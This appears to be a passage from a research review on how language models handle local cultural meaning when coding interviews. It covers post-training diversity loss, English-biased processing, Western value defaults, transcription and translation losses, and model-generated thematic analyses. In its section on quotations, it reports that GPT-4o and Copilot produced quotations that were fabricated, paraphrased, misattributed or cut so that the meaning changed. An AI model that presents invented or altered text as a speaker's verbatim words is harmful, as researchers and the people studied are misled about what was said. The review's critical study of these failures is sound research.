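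Supervised fine-tuning can also narrow a model's answers, sometimes more than preference tuning does. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) studied Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released a copy from every stage of training. The study generated 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much they differed in meaning. By the end of training, one version kept 38% of the base model's variety and another kept 34%. In the first version, supervised fine-tuning on answers from only two other models removed 62% of the variety, and preference tuning removed another 4%. A third version skipped both stages and kept 93%, so training a base model further does not always narrow its answers this much.

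The loss was even larger on questions about contested values, at 78% for the version trained on two models' answers. In story writing, the same version used a wider range of phrases than the base model but told more similar stories. Differently worded codes from several runs of a coding prompt may therefore all express the same interpretation.

Some of the loss of variety is an improvement, because wrong answers disappear. On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect from narrowing among the correct answers. Narrowing among correct answers made up only 38% of the loss on one programming test, but 83% on a test of following instructions. Interview coding has no answer key, so variety that looks like error to one analyst may include the local reading that another was hoping for.

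In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) came close to testing the Zimbabwean example. They told GPT-4o to give one answer 70% of the time and another 30%. In 200 separate calls, it gave the likelier answer every time. When they swapped the percentages, it gave only the other answer. Across three families of open models, the tuned version was worse at this kind of task than its base model. One of those families had reportedly had no preference tuning, which again suggests that supervised fine-tuning is part of the cause.

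A low temperature setting can narrow the output further. Temperature raises the odds between two candidate words to the power 1/temperature. At 0.2, which the study of patient expectations used for coding, odds of 3 to 1 become 243 to 1. At 0, the model always picks the most likely word. Raising the temperature does not reliably fix this. On some of Jang and colleagues' tasks, GPT-4o's internal odds were more than a million to one. Restoring a 70/30 split would have required a temperature of about 17, but the maximum was 2.

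The rarer answers had not disappeared from the model, though. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer American opinion polls as 100 different people, and on average 46% of the simulated answers would have had to change to match the real results. When they instead asked the model to estimate how the public had answered, the figure fell to 22%. Likewise, an analyst who asks for one code may get only the most common interpretation, even when the model could have listed others.

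This narrowing favours whichever reading the model was already most likely to choose, local or not. If the rest of the interview makes the local reading the most likely one, tuning will make the model choose it more consistently. Narrowing is harmful when the model starts from the wrong assumption and has little context to correct it.

### English inside the model

A third mechanism could operate even when neither the interview nor the codes are in English. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, examined four open models with the logit lens. A model processes text in a series of layers, and this technique shows which word it would produce if it stopped at a given layer. As Llama-3.1-70B wrote a French sentence about a boat on a calm lake, the English words "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in the middle layers before the French ones replaced them. Small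 grammatical words such as *le* did not appear in English first.

How often this happened depended on the model. When the models wrote in Mandarin, 71% of Gemma 2's words passed through English, but only 41% of Aya's did. Aya's developers had trained it on 23 languages. The researchers also tried to push the models towards a chosen topic by adding patterns to the models' internal activity. Patterns taken from English sentences worked better than patterns from the language the model was writing in, so the English-like activity seems to influence the output.

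Later work casts doubt on how much English there is in models' internal processing. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) compared methods of measuring this on up to 12 models and 27 languages. Techniques like the logit lens, which translate internal activity into words, found a lot of English. A technique that compared the activity with typical patterns for each language found much less, in the same layers of the same models. English was also weaker in the more multilingual models. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) describes the evidence for language-neutral processing as mixed, while *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) cites work in which models formed shared representations largely regardless of the mix of languages in training.

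A model's reliance on English is easier to observe when it works in visible steps. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026), AI agents given tasks in other languages translated them into English, planned in English and then answered. Two of the models did this more than 99% of the time even when directly told not to. When the researchers removed the translation tool, the agents behaved less consistently across languages, after an adjustment for length. Translating into English therefore helped the agents behave consistently, though behaviour that is consistent across languages may still be wrong.

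Even if a model works largely in English, it does not necessarily interpret people as an American would. An internal state carries far more information than the nearest English word, and Schut and colleagues found that the patterns for one concept differed somewhat between languages. Their tests used words such as "animal" and facts such as capital cities, which have close equivalents across languages. Words like *kufungisisa* are more worrying because their nearest English equivalents leave out important parts of their meaning. Running the same tests on such words would show whether the model's middle layers preserve the distress that *kufungisisa* conveys or only the idea of thinking.

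### Which values models express by default

Most evidence on models' cultural defaults comes from giving them questionnaires written for people. A common measure is the Inglehart–Welzel map, which uses ten survey questions to place countries on two scales. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from "survival" values, centred on economic and physical security, to self-expression values. In 2024, Tao and colleagues placed five GPT models on the map and found them near English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

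*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) repeated the exercise with 12 models. Two refused too many questions to be placed on the map, and the other ten were in its self-expression half. Their exact positions were much less stable. Changing the tone of the prompt from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model by 2.4 units, about the distance between some countries.

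For each model and question, the researchers divided the variation caused by random chance and prompt wording by the spread between models. This noise exceeded the spread in 42% of cases, which is a good reason to distrust any ranking of models by how Western they are. The result casts less doubt on the Western lean the models share, because the ratio also rises when the models all give similar answers.

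Models can depart from their defaults if the prompt names a country. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, asked four recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, to estimate how people in each of 40 countries would answer survey questions. The models generally placed the countries close to where the latest surveys had put them, but their estimates were several years out of date and rarely reproduced cases in which a country's values had changed direction. This suggests that a current model may estimate a society's average values fairly well but miss a recent shift that interviewees are describing.

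### Insiders, outsiders and the language of the prompt

Questionnaires don't show whether a model writes about a culture as an insider or an outsider. Wan, Chen and Chang (2025), in *Which Cultural Lens Do Models Adopt?*, told five models to write scripts in which a reporter interviews local people in one of ten countries. Another model then judged whether the reporter sounded like an insider or an outsider. In GPT-4o's scripts, the reporter sounded like an outsider in 6.5% of those set in the United States, 60% of those set in Zambia and 73% of those set in Papua New Guinea. The other four models, all much smaller, also wrote as outsiders least often about the United States, though all four wrote about India as insiders more than half the time.

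The prompts did not give the reporter a nationality, so an outsider in Zambia is a valid choice. The inconsistency is stronger evidence of bias, because the models could just as easily have written about a foreign correspondent in Ohio. The vocabulary also differed, with "inclusion" and "individualism" among the words most typical of the American scripts, and "feathers" and "headdresses" among those most typical of the scripts set in Papua New Guinea. A model that writes up interviews as an outsider might pick out what would strike a visitor and leave out what matters to the speaker.

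Zhao and colleagues measured what share of the dishes, books, songs and other items in a text came from the country named in the prompt. For nearly all countries and models, naming the country raised this share most when the prompt was in English, probably because so much of the training text is in English. For a small Llama model, naming India raised the share of Indian items by 17 percentage points in English but only 9 in Hindi.

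However, prompts in a country's own language produced slightly more variety, with an average of 26.5 different items against 23.6 in other languages. English may therefore bring out what is recognisably Indian but reduce variety. The researchers had also planned to include Hausa and Yoruba, but dropped them because the open models' texts were so poor and often unrelated to the prompt. For speakers of those languages, such models' lack of basic competence is a more immediate problem than cultural bias.

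### Chinese and regional models

Researchers can't count on avoiding an American lean by choosing a model developed outside the US. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compared ten Chinese and ten American models with thousands of people from both countries, using the World Values Survey and a questionnaire on moral beliefs. All 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. Prompting them in Chinese or giving them a Chinese persona made only a small difference.

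Other comparisons also suggest that models developed or trained outside the West can lean Western. Nguyen and Ahmad mapped the Chinese model Yi-6B to almost exactly the position Tao and colleagues had found for the average GPT model. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that Chinese models matched American culture better than American models did. Earlier research that Nguyen and Ahmad cite found Western defaults even in models trained only on Arabic.

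However, Plum and colleagues describe a comparison, based partly on open-ended answers, in which Chinese and American models each reflected some values of their country of origin. Zhao and colleagues found that models did somewhat better on their home regions. A model's origin seems to have some influence, but not enough for a researcher to assume that a Chinese model will interpret Chinese interviews as a Chinese analyst would.

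The weak effect of personas seems to conflict with Daryani and colleagues' finding that naming a country brings models close to its real values. The difference may come from the form of the question. Daryani and colleagues asked for the spread of answers across a population, the kind of request that worked for Jang and colleagues, whereas a persona has to give one answer at a time. Newer models are a less likely explanation, because in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025), GPT-5 and two DeepSeek models stayed close to American answers even when prompted towards China, while the older GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 adapted.

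### From survey answers to interview coding

Survey questions test how a model answers when it has no one else's view to interpret. In coding, the model has the speaker's words and must work out what she meant. People often do this despite differences in values. A secular researcher, for example, can recognise a religious hope without sharing it. A model that answers surveys like an American might therefore code a Ugandan interview well. In the obstetric fistula study, the model's codes closely matched the human ones, which suggests that this can happen.

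The Rohingya interviews are weak evidence in the other direction. ChatGPT overused the code for secular aspirations, as a model with a secular lean might. But the codebook's vocabulary could also explain this, and nobody measured the model's own values alongside its coding.

A more direct test would use passages that community members and outsiders interpret differently. Researchers would give these passages to a range of models and record how often each produced the outsiders' interpretation. They could then check whether models whose survey answers are closer to Americans' did so more often, and whether including the rest of the interview removed that difference. If it did, that would suggest context matters more than a model's values.

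The closest published evidence concerns hiring. *On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias* (Bhandari, 2025) summarises a study by Rao and colleagues in which models scored anonymised transcripts of job interviews from India and the United Kingdom. The Indian candidates received significantly lower scores. The study traced this to style, because the models gave higher scores to varied vocabulary and complex sentences. Changing the names to suggest a different caste or religion made no difference on its own.

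Scoring a candidate differs from interpreting an account, and employers might defend some of those preferences. But the models in this study were responding to what real people had said, and the disadvantage came from how they spoke rather than from any opinion about India. A qualitative codebook with entries such as "confident" or "well informed about treatment" could lead to the same error, and a questionnaire about the model's values would not detect it.

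## What transcription and translation remove before analysis begins

A model can interpret only the text it receives. When an interview took place in Shona or Urdu, that text is often an English translation of a transcript. Transcription and translation, whether done by people or programs, have already determined what the speaker appears to have said. Some of what looks like a model's cultural bias may therefore come from these earlier steps.

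### One answer on its way into English

Suppose the invented Zimbabwean mother answers in Shona but gives the bus fare in English, as "two dollars". A speech-recognition program set to Shona may omit or respell the English words. *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026) lists both errors among those to check for in Kikuyu, Dholuo and Kalenjin. Such switching can be frequent. In *AfriSwitch*, Ashungafac, Awobade and Olatunji (2026) collected online recordings of Africans mixing languages, and the Shona speakers switched almost five times per clip. If the mother uses a dialect word, the program may write a similar-sounding word from standard Shona instead.

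In Shona, the mother would introduce her mother-in-law's remark with *vamwene vakati*, in which the plural prefix *va-* expresses respect. Translating this as "my husband's mother said" removes the respect, which was a small clue that the speaker did not resent the advice. Shona speakers can also leave out the subject of a sentence because the verb marks it, using the same marker for "he" and "she". The translator therefore has to choose between "until he comes home" and "until she comes home". If the family was waiting for an aunt who knew about sick babies, the remark had nothing to do with a husband's permission.

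Finally, *kufungisisa* becomes "thinking too much". The coder now has an English text that omits the fare and describes a wife waiting for her husband and some ordinary worry. "Lack of autonomy" and "worry" would be reasonable codes for that text, so checking the codes against it would not reveal the mistake.

### What a word error rate measures

Researchers usually judge speech recognition by its word error rate, which compares the program's transcript with a careful human one, called the reference:

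word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the reference

A substitution is a wrong word, a deletion is a missing one and an insertion is an extra one. The rate can exceed 100% because insertions count as errors.

Suppose the mother's answer in Shona has 20 words, one of which is *ndaifungisisa*, "I was thinking too much". The first program writes *ndaifunga*, "I was thinking", and gets everything else right. The second program recognises every word but splits two of them in two, and each split counts as a substitution plus an insertion.

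| | Errors | Word error rate | What a reader loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| First program | 1 | 5% | The expression of distress |
| Second program | 4 | 20% | Almost nothing |

Both kinds of error occur in practice. For *WaxalNet* (2026), native speakers of 19 African languages reviewed transcripts and found many errors like the second program's, such as the Acholi word *kacato* written as *ka cato*. Readers can often work out what was meant. The reviewers also found programs repeating themselves endlessly in 14 of the languages, which ruins a transcript but is easy to notice.

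Missing words are harder to notice. In one of Ashungafac and colleagues' Swahili recordings, a speaker describes plastering a building and uses the English phrase "plaster work" three times. Omnilingual, an open system that covers more than 1,600 languages, left it out every time. A reader of the transcript would learn that something was 90% finished but not what. The omission barely affected the system's overall score for Swahili, because most words in the test set were Swahili.

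In tonal languages, word error rate can also make a transcript look worse than it is. In *Linguistically Informed Evaluation of Multilingual ASR for African Languages*, Chen, Adeleke and Downey (2026) report a word error rate of 78.8% for Yoruba, but only 15.1% when they counted errors in individual sound features, so most of the wrong words were close to the right ones. Tones were the hardest part. Without its tone and vowel marks, the Yoruba word *oko* can mean "farm", "husband", "vehicle" or "spear". Context usually shows which one a speaker means, but a short interview answer may not provide enough of it.

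### How accurate speech recognition is now

*AfriVox-v2* (Awobade, Ashungafac and Olatunji, 2026) reports that the best systems get fewer than 5% of words wrong on standard English tests. Its own tests used unscripted speech in African languages. The table compares the lowest error rate any system achieved on this speech with the lowest on the mixed-language recordings.

| Language | Unscripted speech, Awobade and colleagues | Mixed-language speech, Ashungafac and colleagues |
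|---|---|---|
| Kinyarwanda | 6.6% | 30.7% |
| Swahili | 7.1% | 34.1% |
| Zulu | 20.2% | 48.2% |
| Amharic | 24.9% | 24.6% |
| Hausa | 26.9% | 31.8% |
| Yoruba | 27.1% | 45.5% |

The columns come from different recordings and partly different systems, so mixing languages does not explain the whole gap between them. Awobade and colleagues also suspect that some systems had trained on data like the Kinyarwanda and Swahili test recordings. Both papers come from Intron Health, whose Sahara system had the lowest average error rate in each. Even so, the second column is probably closer to what a researcher would get from a conversational interview. Its error rates may even be too low, because the testers told each system the main language of every clip.

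Teams that run open models on their own computers have fewer options. *PazaBench* (Muchai, Mwangi and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 open models on 39 African languages, and the six best had median word error rates of 32% to 40%. Training on the language does not always solve the problem. *Nufo* (Keli, Sanogo and colleagues, 2026) trained existing models further on Ewe, which has millions of speakers in West Africa, but the best still got 38% of words wrong. Chen and colleagues found that models got almost every word wrong in Uneme, an endangered language absent from the models' original training data.

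A single range would mean little for South Asia. *BhashaSutra* (Kumar, Raj and Saha, 2026) surveyed more than 200 datasets for Indian languages and found that most work concentrates on a few relatively well-resourced languages and that researchers evaluate their systems inconsistently. A good score for Hindi is therefore weak evidence of how well a system handles Santhali.

Published rates may also overstate how well the systems perform. *Where Are We At with Automatic Speech Recognition for the Bambara Language?* (2026) notes that projects collecting African speech often forbid slang, language mixing and background noise. All three are common in interviews in people's homes.

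Transcription can be less accurate for one language group than another, which introduces uneven error before anyone starts coding. In northern Nigeria, Hausa and Fulani speakers often live side by side. In Awobade and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3 Flash got 27% of words wrong in Hausa and 73% in Fulani, though the benchmark has only 46 Fulani sentences. If a researcher transcribed both groups' interviews with that system, Fulani speakers might appear to raise fewer concerns because more of their words were lost in transcription.

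### Translators before language models

Researchers translated interviews into English long before they used language models. *Qualitative research in the Arabic language* (Aloudah, 2022) reviewed 31 health studies with Arabic-speaking participants and found that 26 had translated every transcript into English before analysis. There are practical reasons for this. In *‘How would you call this in English?’*, a Dutch researcher explains that she chose English codes for Dutch interviews because the rest of her team could not have read Dutch ones. Cost also affects how much is translated. *Pathways of antibiotic use in Bangladesh* describes a plan to translate only a third of the transcripts in full.

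Researchers often don't report the translator's decisions. *Methodological challenges in cross language qualitative research* assessed 40 studies against recommended practice, and only six met all the criteria. Common failings included omitting the translator from the write-up and not mentioning translation as a limitation.

Sometimes no record of the original wording exists. For *SAFARI* (2026), a collection of stereotypes from sub-Saharan Africa, moderators interviewed people in their preferred languages but, except in Swahili, wrote the answers down in English. Linguists later translated them back. The result looks like original Yoruba or Zulu text, but it contains the linguists' words rather than the speakers'. Volunteers for *TutlAit v1* (2026) listen to Tamazight, an Indigenous language of Morocco, and type what they hear in Arabic, which combines transcription and translation in one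 step.

Translating through an intermediate standard language can remove further meaning. For *5-Dialects-BN* (2026), a collection of Bangla dialect texts, a tool translated the English from standard Bangla versions, not from the original dialect, so the English lost any nuance the standard versions had dropped. The Rohingya interviews took a similar route through Bengali.

Machine translation makes this work cheaper, and some teams check the results carefully. For *Perspectives of stakeholders on barriers to COVID-19 protective behaviors adherence and vaccination*, a native Burmese speaker transcribed interviews with migrant workers in Thailand, translated them with ChatGPT and corrected the output by hand. He had compared ChatGPT with Google Translate and found ChatGPT more accurate and better with cultural nuance. For *Improving Social Interactions Among Adult Carers of Children with Disabilities*,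 a study from Pakistan, the researchers transcribed Urdu interviews with Whisper, translated them with DeepL and coded them with help from ATLAS.ti's AI function. A native Urdu speaker reviewed the English and found only a few minor errors.

The Pakistani team also had a second program translate the English back as a check. This catches many mistakes but would miss the meaning lost from *kufungisisa*. "Thinking too much" could be translated back into Shona as *kufungisisa*, and the translation would pass even though English readers had misunderstood the phrase.

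Checking everything by hand is also hard to sustain in large projects. *Large-Scale Qualitative Research with AI* (Lahlou, Caicedo and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of food systems with about 1,430 hours of recordings from 31 countries. One person working 40 hours a week would need about eight months just to listen to them once.

### Whether translation changes the coding

Few studies have compared the coding of an original with the coding of its translation. Twinn's *An exploratory study examining the influence of translation* (1997) compared three versions of six Cantonese interviews about cervical screening. Two translators independently put the interviews into English, and a third person transcribed them in Chinese. The major categories were much the same across the three versions, but there were some minor differences in themes. Difficulties arose where English had no equivalent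 word or its grammar worked differently. Six interviews are too few to establish how often such differences occur, but the result suggests that translation affects the detail of an analysis more than its main categories.

The closest equivalent for language models is *Language Ideologies in a Multilingual Society* (Milano, Plum and colleagues, 2026), which studied 300 online comments in Luxembourgish, a language with about 400,000 speakers. Two experts coded each sentence for beliefs about language, such as the fear that Luxembourgish is dying out. Four models then coded the original comments and their German, French and English translations. GPT-5's average F1 score across the codes rose from 0.497 on the originals to 0.542 on the English translations. DeepSeek's fell from 0.478 to 0.446, and the other two models' scores hardly changed. Milano and colleagues concluded that keeping the original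 text seemed more appropriate.

The Luxembourgish experiment is good evidence that translating into English is not always necessary, but this may not apply to Shona. Luxembourgish is closely related to German, so a model can draw on what it learned from German text. The comments were also written, so the experiment did not involve speech recognition. It is weaker evidence on whether correcting a machine translation by hand helps, because the corrected and uncorrected translations covered different sentences. An unchanged average can also hide changes in individual codes, since a model may do better on some sentences and worse on others.

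Two smaller checks suggest where to look for such changes. In *An Application of Large Language Models to Coding Negotiation Transcripts* (2024), researchers machine-translated 27 English remarks into Chinese. The model gave 24 the same code in both languages, and the mismatches involved colloquial English phrases that had translated badly. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), native speakers of five languages reviewed labels for whether a chatbot's answer affirmed or resisted a claim. They sometimes changed the labels, which suggests, according to the paper, that machine translation may distort how people perceive agreement and disagreement. Interviewees often express both indirectly, especially to a stranger or someone of higher status.

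### Two causes in one comparison

Translation also makes it harder to interpret studies that compare models with people. Suppose that researchers look for signs of distress in 40 Shona interviews, with these invented results:

| | Reads the Shona | Reads the English |
|---|---|---|
| Human coder | 20 interviews | 12 interviews |
| Model | Not tested | 9 interviews |

If the study compares a person reading Shona with a model reading English, the model appears to miss distress in 11 interviews. But a person reading the English would have missed it in eight of them too, so most of the gap comes from the translation. If both read the English, as in the Ugandan fistula study, the person finds distress in 12 interviews and the model in 9. This looks like fairly close agreement, but the comparison doesn't show that translation had already removed the distress from eight interviews.

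To decide whether to translate, researchers need the result from the untested cell, in which the model codes the original Shona transcripts. If the model found distress in 18 of them, the researchers should stop translating. If it found distress in only four, translation would be helping the model despite what it removes. Researchers cannot predict the result from how translation affects human coders, because in Luxembourg translation helped one model and hurt another. Milano and colleagues tested three of the four cells, leaving out people coding the translations, and Twinn tested the two with human coders.

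Even when human coders and the model all read the text in English, the coders may know things the English leaves out. A Zimbabwean coder who reads "thinking too much" may recognise the Shona expression behind it. Her advantage over the model would then come partly from mentally reversing the translation, and the model might have done better if given the original word.

The same difficulty affects tests of what models know about a culture. In *Evaluating Cultural Awareness of LLMs for Yoruba, Malayalam, and English*, Dawson, Mosunmola and colleagues (2024) used Google Translate to translate English questions about values, then compared models' answers with those of Yoruba and Malayalam speakers. The models' answers matched the speakers' poorly, but the speakers had answered a different, much shorter questionnaire. The mismatch could reflect the models' values, the translation or the different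 questions.

A comparison between languages can give an implausible result. In *Safer in Translation?*, Palnitkar, Suresh and colleagues (2025) tested whether models correct false assumptions hidden in patients' questions about cancer. GPT-4o corrected 84.5% of them in Hindi, against a published figure of 5.8% for the English originals. Palnitkar and colleagues warn that the figures are not directly comparable, because the English one comes from a different set of questions. They also told their translators not to spell out what the English had left implicit, since a patient's hidden assumption is easier to correct once someone has stated it. An interview translator who turns a hint into a plain statement also makes the coder's job easier, but the speaker may have had a reason for only hinting.

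*INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) separates some of these causes by giving models each exam question in both its original language and English. A model that succeeds only in English probably has the knowledge but handles the original language poorly, while one that fails in both probably lacks the knowledge. Researchers could do the same with interviews by having a model code every passage in both languages. However, GPT-5.5 produced the English questions, and a model can fail in English because the translation lost a local meaning, even if it has the relevant knowledge.

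## Local meanings lost in codes, themes and quotations

Analysis can remove meaning even when a transcript reaches the model intact. Suppose a model codes the invented Zimbabwean mother's answer as "transport cost", "family influence" and "emotional distress". All three codes are accurate, and the last interprets *kufungisisa* correctly. But someone who read only the codes would not know that an older relative had advised waiting, or that Shona speakers have their own word for this distress, which a nurse could use with other mothers.

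A code can be accurate and still lose local meaning. A second coder can find a wrong label by comparing it with the passage, but this check can miss lost meaning because a general label fits many different accounts. "Family influence", for example, would fit both a mother influenced by the grandmother and a mother whose husband had forbidden her to go to the clinic. A health programme would want to treat the two families differently, perhaps by inviting the grandmother to the clinic in the first case and talking to the husband in the second.

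All analysis discards detail, but the loss matters when the output merges accounts that the community would keep apart. One way to check is to take two families whose accounts the community would keep apart, give a reader only the codes, themes and quotations, and ask which family they describe. Quotations are especially important because a well-chosen one can restore what a general theme leaves out.

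### Broad themes and missing words

The most detailed example is the Ugandan fistula study, *Efficiency vs Depth in AI-Generated and Human-Synthesized Thematic Analyses*. Its 17 participants, aged 18 to 49, were recovering from surgery for fistula, an injury that commonly leaves women incontinent. A researcher interviewed them in local languages such as Luganda and Runyankore, and both GPT-4o and the human coders worked from English translations. Two of the four coders were based in Uganda and two in the United States. GPT-4o analysed the interviews once with its own codes and once with the researchers' codebook, running on Versa, a secure system at the University of California, San Francisco.

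Working alone, the model produced 39 codes, compared with the researchers' 54. The two lists shared 35 codes, including those that expressed the same concept in different words, so the model lacked 19 of the researchers' codes. But the researchers had taken some of their codes from the interview guide and from theories of behaviour, whereas they told the model to generate its codes independently, so not all 19 are things it overlooked in the women's words.

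The themes differed more than the codes did. These are the ones that describe living with a fistula:

| Analysis | Themes |
|---|---|
| Researchers | Urinary incontinence while sleeping; wearing a diaper or padding; negative emotions; self-hatred |
| Model with its own codes | Physical symptoms; emotional impact |
| Model with the researchers' codebook | Physical symptoms and impact; emotional distress; coping mechanisms |

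The model's labels "physical symptoms" and "emotional impact" could describe almost any illness. The researchers' "self-hatred" is more specific to these women, although their "negative emotions" is as general as anything the model produced.

The model also dropped some everyday vocabulary. Many of the women described their days in terms of "digging", which in Ugandan English usually means cultivating land with a hoe, and carrying a "jerrycan", the plastic container in which people fetch water. The researchers kept both words by quoting them. Neither word appeared in the model's analyses, though the idea of physical activity did. "Physical activity" is accurate, but it could equally mean exercise such as jogging, so a reader could miss the consequences for the women. A woman who cannot dig may be unable to grow food for her family, and one who cannot carry a jerrycan needs someone else to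 bring her water.

The researchers suggest that the model favoured language familiar from its training text, but a simpler explanation is that it summarised the interviews twice. It first summarised each interview in a separate chat, then condensed the 17 summaries into one in a new chat, without seeing the transcripts again. This process would remove most specific words from any set of interviews, and an American patient's "shovelling snow" might also have become physical activity. The researchers acknowledge that the condensing step may have lost information, but they do not report at which step the two words disappeared. They saved the first-round summaries, so searching those for "jerrycan" would show when that word was lost.

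The researchers who compared the two analyses also knew which was the model's, and they treated the human one as the standard. One of them, who had coded transcripts and run the model, made the judgments, and two colleagues reviewed them and agreed with them all. This weakens their conclusion that the model's analysis lacked "narrative depth", which is partly a matter of taste. It matters much less for the missing words, because anyone with the documents can check whether a word is there.

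### Quotations that nobody spoke

A model generates quotations word by word, like any other text, so they may not match the transcript. When GPT-4o analysed the Ugandan interviews with its own codes, it gave eight quotations about living with a fistula, half of which were not in the transcripts. One, attributed to Participant 4, referred to "the respondent" in the third person. It was probably a sentence from the model's own summary, which it had put in quotation marks when condensing the 17 summaries. The second analysis was better, but two of its 11 quotations were paraphrases and one was attributed to the wrong woman.

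Genuine quotations can also mislead if they are cut too short. One woman recalled people telling her she would never heal because a bladder is like a polythene bag, and nobody can pass a needle through one. The model ended its quotation where they told her she was meant to die, leaving out the next sentence, in which she said she had asked herself why she didn't kill herself.

That omission would be serious in any country. But GPT-4o kept the polythene bag, a vivid local expression of the kind a culturally biased model might be expected to drop. It also kept another woman's remark that "your heart is tired", but cut her explanation. She had been using cloths to soak up urine, and when she had no soap she hung them out unwashed, where the neighbours could smell them. In both quotations, GPT-4o kept the local phrasing without the facts needed to understand it.

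*Evaluation of large language models within GenAI in qualitative research* (2025) found similar problems when GPT-4o analysed transcripts from a study of how the COVID-19 pandemic had affected the sexual and reproductive health of girls and young women in rural western Kenya. Two investigators independently assessed the results against criteria for qualitative research. They did not disagree with any of the model's sub-themes, though they thought some were too minor to count as themes. The quotations were much weaker. Many did not clearly support the theme they were meant to illustrate, and some were inaccurate, with changes ranging from a single word to cuts and combinations that altered the meaning.

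Joining parts of an answer can mislead readers even when every word is genuine. If a model shortened the Zimbabwean mother's answer to "The bus costs two dollars … I was thinking too much", her distress would seem to be about money. Searching the transcript for each quotation would catch an invented sentence, but it would miss this one if the program searched for each half separately. It would also miss the cut in the Ugandan woman's account, because she did say everything the model quoted.

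The summary of the Kenyan study also reports that the model itself identified a "lack of cultural understanding", along with other biases related to its training data. The researchers considered these biases relevant, but a model's description of its own faults is weak evidence of cultural bias. The model's training text includes many articles that describe language models as Western and insensitive to cultural nuance, so it might well generate the same criticism when analysing interviews from the United States. The altered quotations are better evidence, because a person can compare them with what the girls said.

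False quotations are common in other research too. Gierbolini-Rivera identified five health studies of how well models extract quotations, and four reported fabricated, paraphrased or wrongly attributed ones. Jowsey, Stapleton and colleagues (2025), in *Frankenstein, thematic analysis and generative artificial intelligence*, tested Microsoft's Copilot and found that on average 58% of its quotations were fabricated. Only 79% of the human researchers' quotations were correct. That November, the team published a notice, *Correction*, replacing the study's incorrect supporting tables and figure on quotations.

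### A theme that the model never found

In a Japanese study, ChatGPT appeared to miss an entire theme. *Evaluating ChatGPT in Qualitative Thematic Analysis With Human Researchers* (Sakaguchi, Sakama and Watari, 2025) used 30 interviews with health workers and patients at an urban and a rural hospital. The interviews were about "sacred moments", meaning experiences of deep connection during medical care. ChatGPT analysed the Japanese transcripts one at a time, three times with a general request for a thematic analysis and once with each of two named methods. One of the interviewers did the human analysis without seeing ChatGPT's results.

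The table shows how many of the 30 interviews ChatGPT assigned to five of the ten themes.

| Theme | Three general runs | Grounded theory | Five-step framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal experiences of sacred moments | 28, 30, 28 | 22 | 25 |
| Building relationships | 26, 26, 28 | 26 | 25 |
| Shared time | 4, 3, 3 | 8 | 8 |
| Difficult to answer, no experience of sacred moments | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 2 |
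| Fate | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

Sakaguchi and colleagues report that ChatGPT's analysis matched the human analyst's more than 80% of the time on descriptive themes, such as the first two in the table, but only about 30% on the last two. They conclude that ChatGPT had trouble with Japanese cultural expressions and implicit emotion.

These percentages are hard to interpret. The published tables give only ChatGPT's counts, and the analyst did not systematically record which themes occurred in which interviews, so nobody can recalculate the agreement. The percentages also closely resemble the frequencies of the themes. The paper gives 83% (25 of 30 interviews) as both the minimum frequency of the common themes and the minimum agreement on them, and it describes themes found in fewer than nine interviews (30%) as the ones identified less consistently. The reported agreement may therefore partly reflect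 how often ChatGPT found a theme.

If so, a low percentage would not necessarily be a failure, because some themes are rare. Suppose the analyst found fate in two of 30 interviews and ChatGPT found it in none. They would agree on the other 28 interviews, or 93%, but ChatGPT would have found 0% of the interviews where the analyst saw the theme. Neither figure is close to 30%. If ChatGPT still found none, the analyst would have had to find fate in 21 interviews for the two to agree on only 30%, but according to the paper, the theme came up in fewer than three.

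The consistent zeros are more informative than the percentage, but they may not have a cultural cause. Sakaguchi and colleagues define the theme as attributing events to forces beyond human control, and give the example "No matter how much we try, some things are determined by fate." If interviewees put it that plainly, understanding them required no special knowledge of Japan. ChatGPT may have coded such remarks under a broader theme. The analyst had met the people she was writing about and could notice an idea recurring across interviews, whereas ChatGPT received only one transcript at a time and a short prompt.

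The other low-scoring theme is also ambiguous. The interview guide drew on earlier English-language research, so some people may have struggled to answer because the idea of a sacred moment was unfamiliar to them. That would be an important local finding about both the question and the answers. A model could easily overlook people who had no sacred moment to describe if it looks for themes in the descriptions.

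These doubts matter because the two percentages have spread beyond the original study. Gierbolini-Rivera reviewed 42 studies and writes in the summary that agreement often exceeded 80% for descriptive themes but fell to about 30% for culturally nuanced ones.

 

The first figure summarises several studies. Gierbolini-Rivera also cites, for example, 80% agreement in a study of ChatGPT-3.5 and 83% in a study of interviews from a community eye clinic. The 30% figure comes only from Sakaguchi and colleagues, so it is not a general estimate of how well models handle cultural material. Kempny and colleagues use the same Japanese study as their example of a model's cultural limits, so the two reviews add no independent support for the figure.

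### Traditional language in videos about cow urine

If models lose local meaning because they fail to recognise local references, they should handle traditional vocabulary worse than scientific vocabulary. Two studies of Indian YouTube videos about *gomutra*, or cow urine, allow a rough check. Cows are sacred in Hinduism, and some people promote *gomutra* as a remedy for conditions from constipation to cancer, without scientific support.

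For *When Cow Urine Cures Constipation on YouTube*, Khan, Kandala and colleagues (2026) collected 30 videos in English, Hindi and Urdu and used GPT-4 to translate the transcripts into English. They then used GPT-4o to pick out traditional terms, such as *amrit* (the nectar of the gods), and scientific ones, such as "antioxidants". A Hindi-speaking member of the team labelled a third of the transcripts by hand for comparison. GPT-4o's F1 score was 59% for traditional terms and 52% for scientific terms.

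GPT-4o did poorly on both, missing 44% of the traditional terms and 47% of the scientific ones. With about ten transcripts and a single human labeller, the difference is too small to show that the model was better at traditional language. A cultural explanation would predict that it was worse, but nothing in these results suggests that.

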